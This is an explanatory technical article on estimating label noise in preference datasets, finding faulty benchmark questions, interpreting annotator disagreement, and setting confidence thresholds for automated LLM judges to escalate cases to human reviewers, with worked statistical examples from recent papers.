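A model trained on faulty labels can find the faults if an error is equally likely on any pair, because the correct label is still the more common one. Suppose 90% of careful people would choose A and 30% of all labels are then flipped at random. A still receives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the labels, so a good reward model will score it higher, but less confidently than without the flips. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This check works only for scattered errors. If most annotators reward evasive answers, the reward model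 learns to do the same and gives the correct labels a low probability.

Several groups have used such disagreements to estimate how much label noise a whole dataset contains. The results differ widely:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Method | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | Cleanlab | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | people | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| HH-RLHF | people | Hölder-DPO | about 25% |
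| UltraFeedback | model | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | people | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and model | Cleanlab | 1.4% |

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated the Cleanlab figures in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* by dividing the number of flagged items by the total. Cleanlab is an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Its standard method averages the classifier's probability of "good" across items labelled good, and its probability of "bad" across items labelled bad. If the average for "good" is 70% and the classifier gives an item labelled "bad" an 85% chance of being good, Cleanlab flags that item.

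The result depends on how well the classifier predicts. A classifier that had learned nothing would give probabilities scattered around the average whatever the label, and Cleanlab would flag about half the items. It flagged 48% of SHP, which consists of Reddit replies. A rate that close to half could mean that the labels are almost worthless, or that the classifier can't predict what Reddit users like.

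The HH-RLHF figure may also count some correct labels as errors. Pan and colleagues train models that score one answer at a time, and they count 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. They seem to have treated each answer as a separate item, labelled good if the annotator chose it and bad if not. But an annotator can correctly reject a good answer because the other one is better, and the rejected answer would then look mislabelled when seen alone. HelpSteer's labels don't have this problem because its annotators scored each answer for helpfulness. This difference may explain part of the gap between 39% and 3.6%.

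UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and a single model's choices are easier to predict than those of many people. A low figure in the table shows that labels are predictable, but they may still be wrong.

The 25% for HH-RLHF comes from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Their method, Hölder-DPO, trains a language model directly on the pairs but gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model finds unlikely. Write s for the probability-like score that the trained model gives to the label on a pair. With the team's default setting, the noise estimate comes to

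estimated noise = 1 − mean(s) × mean(s²) / mean(s³)

If s is 0.9 on 75 pairs and almost 0 on 25, the estimate is 25%, which is correct. If s is instead 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.6 on the other half, the model agrees with every label, but the estimate is 7%. This happens because the method assumes that correct labels score high and wrong ones score close to zero, so it counts close calls partly as errors.

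The estimate can also be too low. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a test with film reviews, the estimate was 24% with the default setting and up to 44% with other settings. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF with flipped labels, the estimates were much closer to the true share. The 25% estimate for the original data is therefore plausible, but it has a wide margin of error.

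The team also read some of the pairs their method removed. Many had prompts asking for information that an assistant should refuse to give, and both answers gave it. It's hard to call either label on such a pair an error, since the annotator had to choose between two bad answers. According to GPT-4, removing the suspect pairs improved the trained models. That is a good reason to remove them, but it doesn't show that the annotators were careless.

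Methods of this kind cannot distinguish mistakes from minority preferences. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer a detailed answer and 20 sincerely prefer a short one. A model trained on their labels learns to favor the detailed answer, so all 20 labels for the short one look suspicious. Whether those labels count as noise depends on whose preferences the data is supposed to represent, which the scores don't show.

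To estimate the error rate from the flags, people have to relabel random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged pairs. For example, if software flags 39% of the pairs, and people find errors in half of the flagged sample and 5% of the unflagged one, the estimated error rate is 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 23%.

### Faulty test questions

Reviewers can verify a flag more easily when the test question has a correct answer, because they can redo a sum or look at a photograph again without having to decide whose preferences to follow.

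The best-known early study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used the approach behind Cleanlab to search ten popular test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. Crowd workers then reviewed flagged items, seeing both the original label and the one the algorithm suggested. On average, they confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so correcting every flagged label automatically would have introduced nearly as many errors as it removed. Reading only the flagged items was still far more efficient than reading everything, since the estimated error rate across the ten sets was 3.3%. That rate is a lower bound, because nobody checked the items that the algorithm passed.

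The algorithm faces a different task in preference data, so the share of wrong flags may not be half there too. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat Pan and colleagues' 39% as a count of errors.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for faulty questions by comparing many models' right and wrong answers. If a test measures one general ability, models with high total scores should do better on each question than models with low ones. Suppose the five best models answer 12 to a sum, the five worst answer 14, and the answer key says 14. Being marked correct on this question then correlates negatively with the total score, so an expert should check the key. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method sent to experts had problems. A language model can review the flagged questions first to save the experts time.

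The 84% is a best case. The method misses an error in the answer key if all the models make the same mistake. It can also flag a valid question that tests a different skill from the rest, such as the only one in Swahili, so the expert should decide whether to delete a flagged question.

A simpler way to find faulty questions is to check the ones that strong models fail. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software and automated tests check the fixes. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

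That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59% doesn't apply to the remaining problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems where faults were most likely. Auditing only the problems that models fail also misses tests that accept broken solutions, so an audit should include some problems that models appear to solve.

Questions written by experts can also have these faults. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a corrected version in June 2026. The new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Few people can check such questions, and for a long time models failed most of the hardest ones, so a wrong answer key would not have stood out. As models improve, their confident disagreement with the key becomes a more useful sign that the key may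 be wrong.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass most of these checks. It would give the same verdict when asked again or when the answers were swapped, and its preferences would never form a cycle, because answers can always be ranked by length. Only hidden questions where the better answer is the shorter one would catch it.

Real judges fall between this extreme and a good judge. Shaik and colleagues found that 60% to 69% of the verdicts that survived the swap matched the reference, depending on the judge, so at least three in ten were still wrong. The swap check did remove many bad verdicts, since those that changed with the order were right about half the time.

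Agreement between judges has the same limit, since different models can share an error. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The team checked the judges for unusable scores, bias towards related models and agreement with one another, and used the results to choose which judges experts should check. On six of seven measures, two judges running on local hardware agreed with the commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. No dental hygienist has yet graded the answers, so nobody knows whether the judges' scores are correct.

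## When is disagreement between people not a mistake?

Four people can compare the same two answers and split two against two without any of them making a mistake. A developer who treats every split as label noise will take the majority vote or throw the pair away. Either choice loses information if people had good reasons to differ.

### Four causes of a split vote

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a PRISM conversation in which someone asked a model when the world would end and the model just repeated the question. One annotator gave this reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. It's hard to see what anyone could like about it, so the 47 was probably a lapse of attention.

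Annotators also disagree when a request is underspecified. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes a robust and scalable server in the first person. The other prints the line where a user would type a command, along with the question "Now what?" Both follow the request, so annotators have to guess which version the user wanted.

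People can also understand a request the same way and still prefer different answers because their tastes or values differ. One model wrote 356 words when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Some people want the list of factors to consider, while others want the short reply. Values matter more for "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?", where one answer lists some ways and the other rejects the idea.

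Finally, people sometimes answer without having a settled opinion. A PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Perhaps this person had no view on how good the greeting was and gave a number only because the form required one.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose the better answer or a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The team treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a difference of two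 or more as a significant one.

A pair counts as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a significant preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who downloads it sees less disagreement about what people want than the annotators expressed.

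The researchers then read 100 split pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
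| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Overall, Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to matters such as style or an underspecified prompt.

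This is good evidence that a majority vote often overrules a reasonable preference. How often this happens is less certain, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. Many pairs that nobody disagrees about also contain a long answer and a short one, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. Three of the researchers also independently labelled the causes for 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6). Errors still contribute to up to a quarter of the splits, so many splits still need to be checked for mistakes.

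### How reward models and judges treat split pairs

When annotators are split over which of two answers is better, an ordinary reward model should ideally give the answers similar scores, but it mostly doesn't. One of the team's models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when some significantly preferred one answer and some the other.

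The team then tested whether a small score gap could identify the pairs that split people. Given one pair with a strong split and one on which people agreed, choosing the pair with the smaller gap found the split pair 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance. Training on every vote instead of the majority label made the models less confident in general but no better at this test.

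Part of the problem is that the Bradley-Terry formula has no way to distinguish a split from a tie. If everyone finds two answers equally good, the model should predict 50%. If half of people strongly prefer each answer, it should also predict 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that predicts an average score μ for each answer and a spread σ, which describes how much people differ about it. The gap between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

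r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The second term is the variance of the gap. The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one answer will often like a similar one. A gap within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predictions to match the share of annotators who gave each rating.

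Suppose the average gap is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split equally between the two answers.

This model predicted individual choices about as accurately as ordinary models and picked out the split pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A related model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are better than chance but too weak to replace asking several people.

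On MultiPref, a model judge with a widely used prompt named a winner about as often when people were strongly split (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences diverge. This is debatable, since a judge meant to predict the majority's choice should name a winner when three out of four people prefer the same response. But a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell whether people disagreed.

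The judge also favored particular policies. In split pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, it preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.9.

These preferences can affect benchmark scores. The team used their split detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. On six others, a model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. The numbers are small, but a developer who tells a model to refuse or ask in doubtful cases would lose points for it.

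### Answers without a settled opinion

Zhang and colleagues assume that most annotators had a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, citing a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers depend on the wording.

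Besides the usual repeats and order swaps, the team proposes rewording an item and asking several questions about the same value to see whether the responses are consistent. They interpret responses that change over time as a sign that the annotator has no attitude, and responses that change with the wording as a sign that the annotator formed an opinion on the spot. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all of these tests, even if the developer meant something else.

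The team found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator's two scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as answers without an attitude, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as misreadings of the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. They put every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk in the no-attitude group, but partly because they couldn't imagine a preference about such content, so this result is close to circular. Careless clicking by a tired annotator would have produced the same scores.

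In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. To test whether wording affected the ratings, the team picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. That person seems to have missed the same danger when it was worded differently, though only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

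Removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements.

This conclusion is doubtful because of how they measured inconsistency. Here they calculated the variance of an annotator's ratings across all the prompts that person had rated on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a baseline for that annotator. They did not use repeated prompts, and different prompts on a theme can deserve different ratings. Someone who gives 10 to a harmless question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking is making a sensible distinction, but it raises their inconsistency score.

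The link with strictness may also be an artifact of the measure. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with an average of m can't have a variance above m(100 − m). With an average of 50, the standard deviation can be as high as 50, but with an average of 95 it can't exceed about 22. Ratings near the top of the scale look consistent because they have little room to vary. The annotator's baseline corrects for how that person uses the scale in general, but probably not for this limit on themes where nearly every prompt is plainly harmful.

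This kind of filter could also remove a group's view. Suppose a third of annotators think questions about using drugs safely are harmless and questions about selling drugs are harmful, while the rest rate any mention of drugs as harmful. The first group's ratings will vary much more, so the filter would tend to remove that group, and the verdicts would become stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in how inconsistent people were, so the filter probably doesn't single out women or conservatives, for instance. But it could still single out people who share a view on drugs, since they needn't share any of those traits. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

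Repeating items would be a fairer way to filter annotators. Evaluators should also compare the result with removing the same number of annotators at random, because close verdicts flip easily. If 60% of people would call a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will still call it harmless 32% of the time. Even unstable answers can be useful. The team accepts that someone who chooses A over B three times out of four may have a weak preference worth learning from.

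### When more than one rating is defensible

One person may also think that two ratings are equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It is hidden on most rating forms because annotators must pick one option, and how they choose between reasonable ratings can determine which LLM judge appears to be best.

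Suppose 30% of annotators label a comment toxic and 70% label it not toxic. Write t for the share who choose "toxic", and β for the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Then

share who accept "toxic" = t + β(1 − t)

If β is 0.3, the share is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 51%. Suppose one judge calls the comment toxic and another doesn't. The second agrees with the majority label, so it scores better on the usual check. But if the developer wants to filter comments that most people could reasonably call toxic, the first judge made the right decision.

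The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested this with five models and a public dataset of online comments. Selecting by agreement with majority labels always favored Claude Sonnet 3.5. With β at 0.3, Sonnet made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%. With β at 0.2 or below, Sonnet was the right choice.

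The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge that the standard method selected performed 31% worse than the one selected by allowing several acceptable ratings. The original annotators could give only one answer, so the researchers had to assume values for β. The models are also old now.

An easy fix is to let annotators tick every rating they find reasonable, or to offer a "maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are defensible. In the team's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. For preference pairs, "it depends on what the user wants" should be a separate option from "equally good".

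### Experts on subjective tasks

Experts don't necessarily share a single standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Without any adjustment, the model's scores matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The experts seem to have very different standards, although they may also have scored different proposals.

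The experts also wrote down their criteria. Adding these to a description of the expert's background made the adjusted model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores, since they filled in the questionnaire afterwards. A larger model might make better use of the criteria. Still, one expert's score for innovativeness is an opinion, even when it is used as a gold label.

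### What to do with a split pair

Developers can check whether a split among annotators reflects settled views by asking them the same question again a week or two later. If they nearly always repeat their own choice, the split reflects lasting differences between them. If they repeat it no more often than two random annotators agree, they are in effect answering at random, with the same odds for everyone.

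Developers should fix the instructions when annotators understood the task differently and there is a right way to understand it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, separates ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous prompt, such as the PostgreSQL one, lacks context, and adding "reply only with what the database would print" would settle it. A vague criterion, such as whether a text contains a "stereotype", needs a definition in the guidelines. It's sensible to try the new wording on perhaps 50 split pairs before relabelling thousands. But a rule can also create artificial agreement. If the guidelines say that shorter is better, annotators will agree about the necklace answers even though users still disagree.

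When people disagree because of taste or values, developers should keep every vote, along with an anonymous code for the person who cast it. They should train a reward model that can represent a spread of preferences, and evaluate the judge by comparing the share of votes it predicts with the actual share. A handful of votes per pair gives only a rough estimate of that share. If 70% of people prefer the same answer, four annotators will still split evenly 26% of the time. Pooling many similar pairs makes the shares more reliable.

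Some disagreements call for different annotators. If people disagree because only some of them noticed a mathematical error, one person who can check the proof is more useful than ten extra votes. If the question is whether a joke about a minority is offensive, the panel should include enough members of that minority for their votes to be reported separately, because an overall average could hide that most of them object.

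Discarding a prompt makes sense when repeated questions show that hardly anyone has a stable view, as may be true of greetings. Zhang and colleagues would also remove divisive prompts from tests of general ability. When people disagree about refusals, it is better to move the prompts to a separate test and score the responses against the developer's written policy, because a model's behavior often matters most in these cases. The votes are worth keeping either way, since another team may want to serve the people in the minority.

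## When should an automated judge hand a case to a person?

Developers would rather let the judge decide the pairs it is likely to get right and send the rest to people. Asking several people about every pair would show which pairs they disagree on, but it would remove most of the reason for having an automated judge. Developers usually choose which pairs to send based on the judge's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its own verdict. But a confidence of 90% doesn't mean that people will agree with the verdict 90% of the time, so developers need human labels to set the confidence threshold.

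### Choosing the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to do this for evaluation. In their method, selective evaluation, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise it abstains. The user picks α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the chosen threshold misses this target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold then satisfies

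P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Where several annotators have labelled an item, "people" means the majority.

To test a threshold, software takes the n items in the calibration set on which the judge is confident enough and counts the k verdicts that differ from the human label. The observed rate k/n can be low by luck, so the software calculates an upper bound for the true rate:

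upper bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n items if each has a chance R of disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of seeing this few disagreements is δ. The threshold passes if the bound is at most α.

Suppose a team accepts 10% disagreement and a 10% chance of error, and has a calibration set of 500 pairs:

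| Threshold | Items retained | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 250 | 21 | 8.4% | 11.1% | fail |

If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer disagreements only about 3% of the time, so the team can rule that rate out. A sample of 250 would contain 21 or fewer about 23% of the time, too often to rule out 10%. The sample of 250 would have passed only with 18 or fewer disagreements.

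The search starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops at the first failure. The team in the example uses 0.90 and never tests 0.80, even if 0.80 would have passed. Because the search stops at the first failure, every test can use the full 10% chance of error. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the strictest bad threshold passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. A team that tested 20 thresholds in any order and kept the lowest one that passed would have 20 chances to accept a bad threshold. The standard correction would divide the 10% by 20, and at 0.5% a threshold with even 12 disagreements in 200 would fail.

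The team should also fix the starting threshold for the search in advance, choosing one that is likely to retain at least a few dozen items. With fewer than 22 retained items, a threshold fails even if there are no disagreements, because 0.9^21 is still above 10%.

The guarantee holds only on average over everything the judge decides. If 90% of those items are casual chat with 5% disagreement and 10% are legal questions with 50% disagreement, the overall rate is 9.5% and the threshold is valid, although the judge does no better than chance on the legal questions. A team that cares about legal questions needs a separate calibration set for them.

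The guarantee also covers agreement with human annotators, not accuracy. In one example from Jung and colleagues, a user asks who Nicola Tesla is. One answer is "A great electrical engineer". The other is a full paragraph that wrongly calls Tesla "she" and credits him with discovering alternating current. The small model Mistral-7B was confident enough to choose the paragraph, and every annotator chose it too.

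### Simulated annotators

This procedure can use any confidence score, but a poor one forces the judge to abstain on most items. Jung and colleagues tried two scores, the probability the judge assigned to its verdict and the confidence it stated when asked. Both were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo matched people's choices 72% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 22 percentage points. Mistral-7B assigned a higher probability to a correct verdict than to an incorrect one only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

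Their alternative is to have the judge imitate several people. The judge gives a verdict several times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's past choices in the prompt. Its confidence is the average probability of the winning answer. If five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.68.

This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap to about 10 points and Mistral-7B's from 37 to under 8. However, imitation of real people explains only a small part of the gain. When the team kept the examples but randomized the choices in them, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to about 11 points. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, random choices produced about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the results.

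The extra calls also add little coverage for their cost. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85% agreement, a setup with one simulated annotator decided 60.9% of items, for about two thirds of what it would cost to have GPT-4 judge every item once. Using five simulated annotators raised coverage to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost. Both versions met the target about equally often, because the calibration step maintains the guarantee regardless of how good the score is.

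### From cheap judges to strong ones

A weak judge whose confidence reliably indicates when it is right can save money by deciding the easy items. Jung and colleagues therefore use a cascade of three judges. Every item goes to Mistral-7B first, then to GPT-3.5-turbo if Mistral abstains, and to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo also abstains.

Each judge has its own threshold, which the software sets using only the calibration items that earlier judges passed on to it. The software also divides the chance of error among the judges, so with three judges and a total of 10%, each gets about 3.3%. If all three thresholds are valid, so is the cascade, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates. Dividing the chance of error makes the test for each judge stricter. Fourteen disagreements in 200 would pass for a single judge in the earlier example, but would fail for a judge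 in a cascade of three.

For the main test, the team split the TL;DR data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 items for calibration and the rest to see whether agreement reached the 90% target:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
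| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The judges are all several generations old, but the third and fourth rows still show that a team that picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate will miss its target about half the time. Here the exact bound nearly doubled the success rate and reduced coverage by two points. The cheaper judges made more than half of the cascade's decisions.

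Using a cascade assumes that one order of judges, from weak to strong, suits every item. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, compared cascades with a design that calls specialist judges only for certain kinds of item, such as a safety judge for suspicious requests. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges detect when an answer ignores the instructions, specialists reduced the squared error from 0.211 to 0.188 but increased the average number of judge calls from 2.5 to 3.5. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the cascade was slightly better with about the same number of calls. Specialists seem worth the extra calls when software can identify beforehand which items need them.

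### After the last judge abstains

The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* returns no verdict when its last judge, GPT-4-turbo, isn't confident enough. At a 90% target, this happened for 44% of the summaries. Giving those items to people is a further step that isn't part of the cascade or covered by its guarantee.

Dropping the comparisons that the judge leaves undecided, instead of handing them to a person, would distort an evaluation. Suppose the judge decides 55.7% of comparisons, and one model wins 70% of those and 50% of the rest. Its true win rate is 61%, but a leaderboard based only on the decided comparisons would show 70%. The undecided ones have to enter the average somehow, though *How many human labels does a trustworthy automated score need?* is a separate question.

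*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that escalation rates don't measure what happens to the escalated cases. A test of the whole system therefore has to include the human reviewers.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for labelling data that sends the most uncertain items to people. A fast model labels items with uncertainty up to a first threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the first threshold and a second, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, software estimates the error for many pairs on a calibration set, adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound, and picks the cheapest pair whose bound meets the error target. The target applies to all the labels together, including the human ones.

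On 500 competition mathematics problems, this method reduced the calculated cost of labelling by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, while the error rate stayed below 5%. But the test used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels. The method assumes that every human label is correct, which is least plausible for the hard items that people receive. Suppose models label 80% of the items and get 5% of those wrong, which adds 4 percentage points to the overall error rate. If people get 15% of the remaining items wrong, they add another 3 points that the guarantee doesn't cover.

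Instead of fixing an error rate, a developer can compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. If s is the probability that the judge is right and a reviewer always catches its errors, a review pays for itself when

s < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, a person should review every case where the judge's verdict has less than a 90% chance of being right. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They train a small classifier to estimate the chance that the verdict is right from the judge's probabilities, its stated confidence and similar signals. In their setting a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a mistake, so the same rule gives a threshold of 0.36. Their cost formula counts errors twice, because it adds a cost for each missed error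 and also gives credit for each caught one. This raises the ideal threshold to 0.68, so the formula needs correcting before the method is reused.

Reviewers also have limited time. If a judge escalates 80 cases a day and the experts can handle 60, the queue grows by 20 cases a day regardless of the threshold's guarantees. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) counts the length of the queue as part of the penalty for each escalation. It also accounts for the fact that live systems get feedback on the judge's accuracy only from escalated cases, after an expert has reviewed them. Its algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the judge's accuracy and escalates more cases while evidence is scarce.

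### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a cheaper confidence score and a less strict calibration rule. The score builds on the swap check, but instead of comparing the two verdicts, software averages the two probabilities that the judge gives to answer A:

p = (p_A first + p_A second) / 2

uncertainty = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.91 when it comes second, the average is 0.93 and the uncertainty is 0.25. If the second probability is 0.15 instead, the average is 0.55 and the uncertainty is 0.69, almost the maximum. Averaging over both orders therefore correctly produces high uncertainty when a judge chooses whichever answer comes first.

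In a comparison on MT-Bench with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this score ranked a correct verdict above an incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators, and it took two calls instead of five. The comparison is a little unfair to simulated annotators, because Badshah and colleagues counted five votes, which allowed only three confidence values (3/5, 4/5 or 5/5), whereas Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities. The new score also requires the probabilities of the judge's first token, which some commercial models don't provide. It forces the judge to give an immediate verdict, which exaggerated order effects in the experiments of Villuri and colleagues.

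The calibration rule is simple. If the judge retains n items at some threshold and disagrees with people on k of them, the threshold is acceptable when

k ≤ αn − 1

The team then takes the most generous acceptable threshold. With a 10% target, this rule allows up to 19 disagreements in 200 or 24 in 250, so the 21 in 250 that failed the exact test would pass. The rule is more lenient because it is designed to keep the disagreement rate at or below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets. *Trust or Escalate* instead limits the chance that any one calibration set leads to a bad threshold, which is the guarantee a team needs if it calibrates once and then relies on the result.

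The average guarantee also holds less generally than the paper claims. For example, a judge may be wrong on 12% of items and have an uncertainty score unrelated to its errors. No threshold can then meet a 10% error target, so the rule should reject every threshold. But it will accept one whenever the judge is right on the ten calibration items with the lowest uncertainty, which has a 28% chance (0.88^10), and 12% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong. The proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items, even though the rule chooses the threshold using the calibration items alone.

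The rule worked well in tests with informative scores and 1,000 items in each calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits of three datasets, four open models had average errors between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because these averages were so close to the 10% limit, many individual splits must have exceeded it. The share of pairs a model decided depended heavily on the model and the task, ranging from 25% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. When the limit was lowered to 5%, the smallest model decided only 2% of the MT-Bench pairs.

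### Is the judge ignorant, or do people disagree?

All these methods escalate an item when the judge is uncertain which answer most people would choose. The judge may be uncertain because it has too little information about what people think, or because it predicts that they are divided. Having more people label the item reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, since more votes on an evenly split question will still be evenly split.

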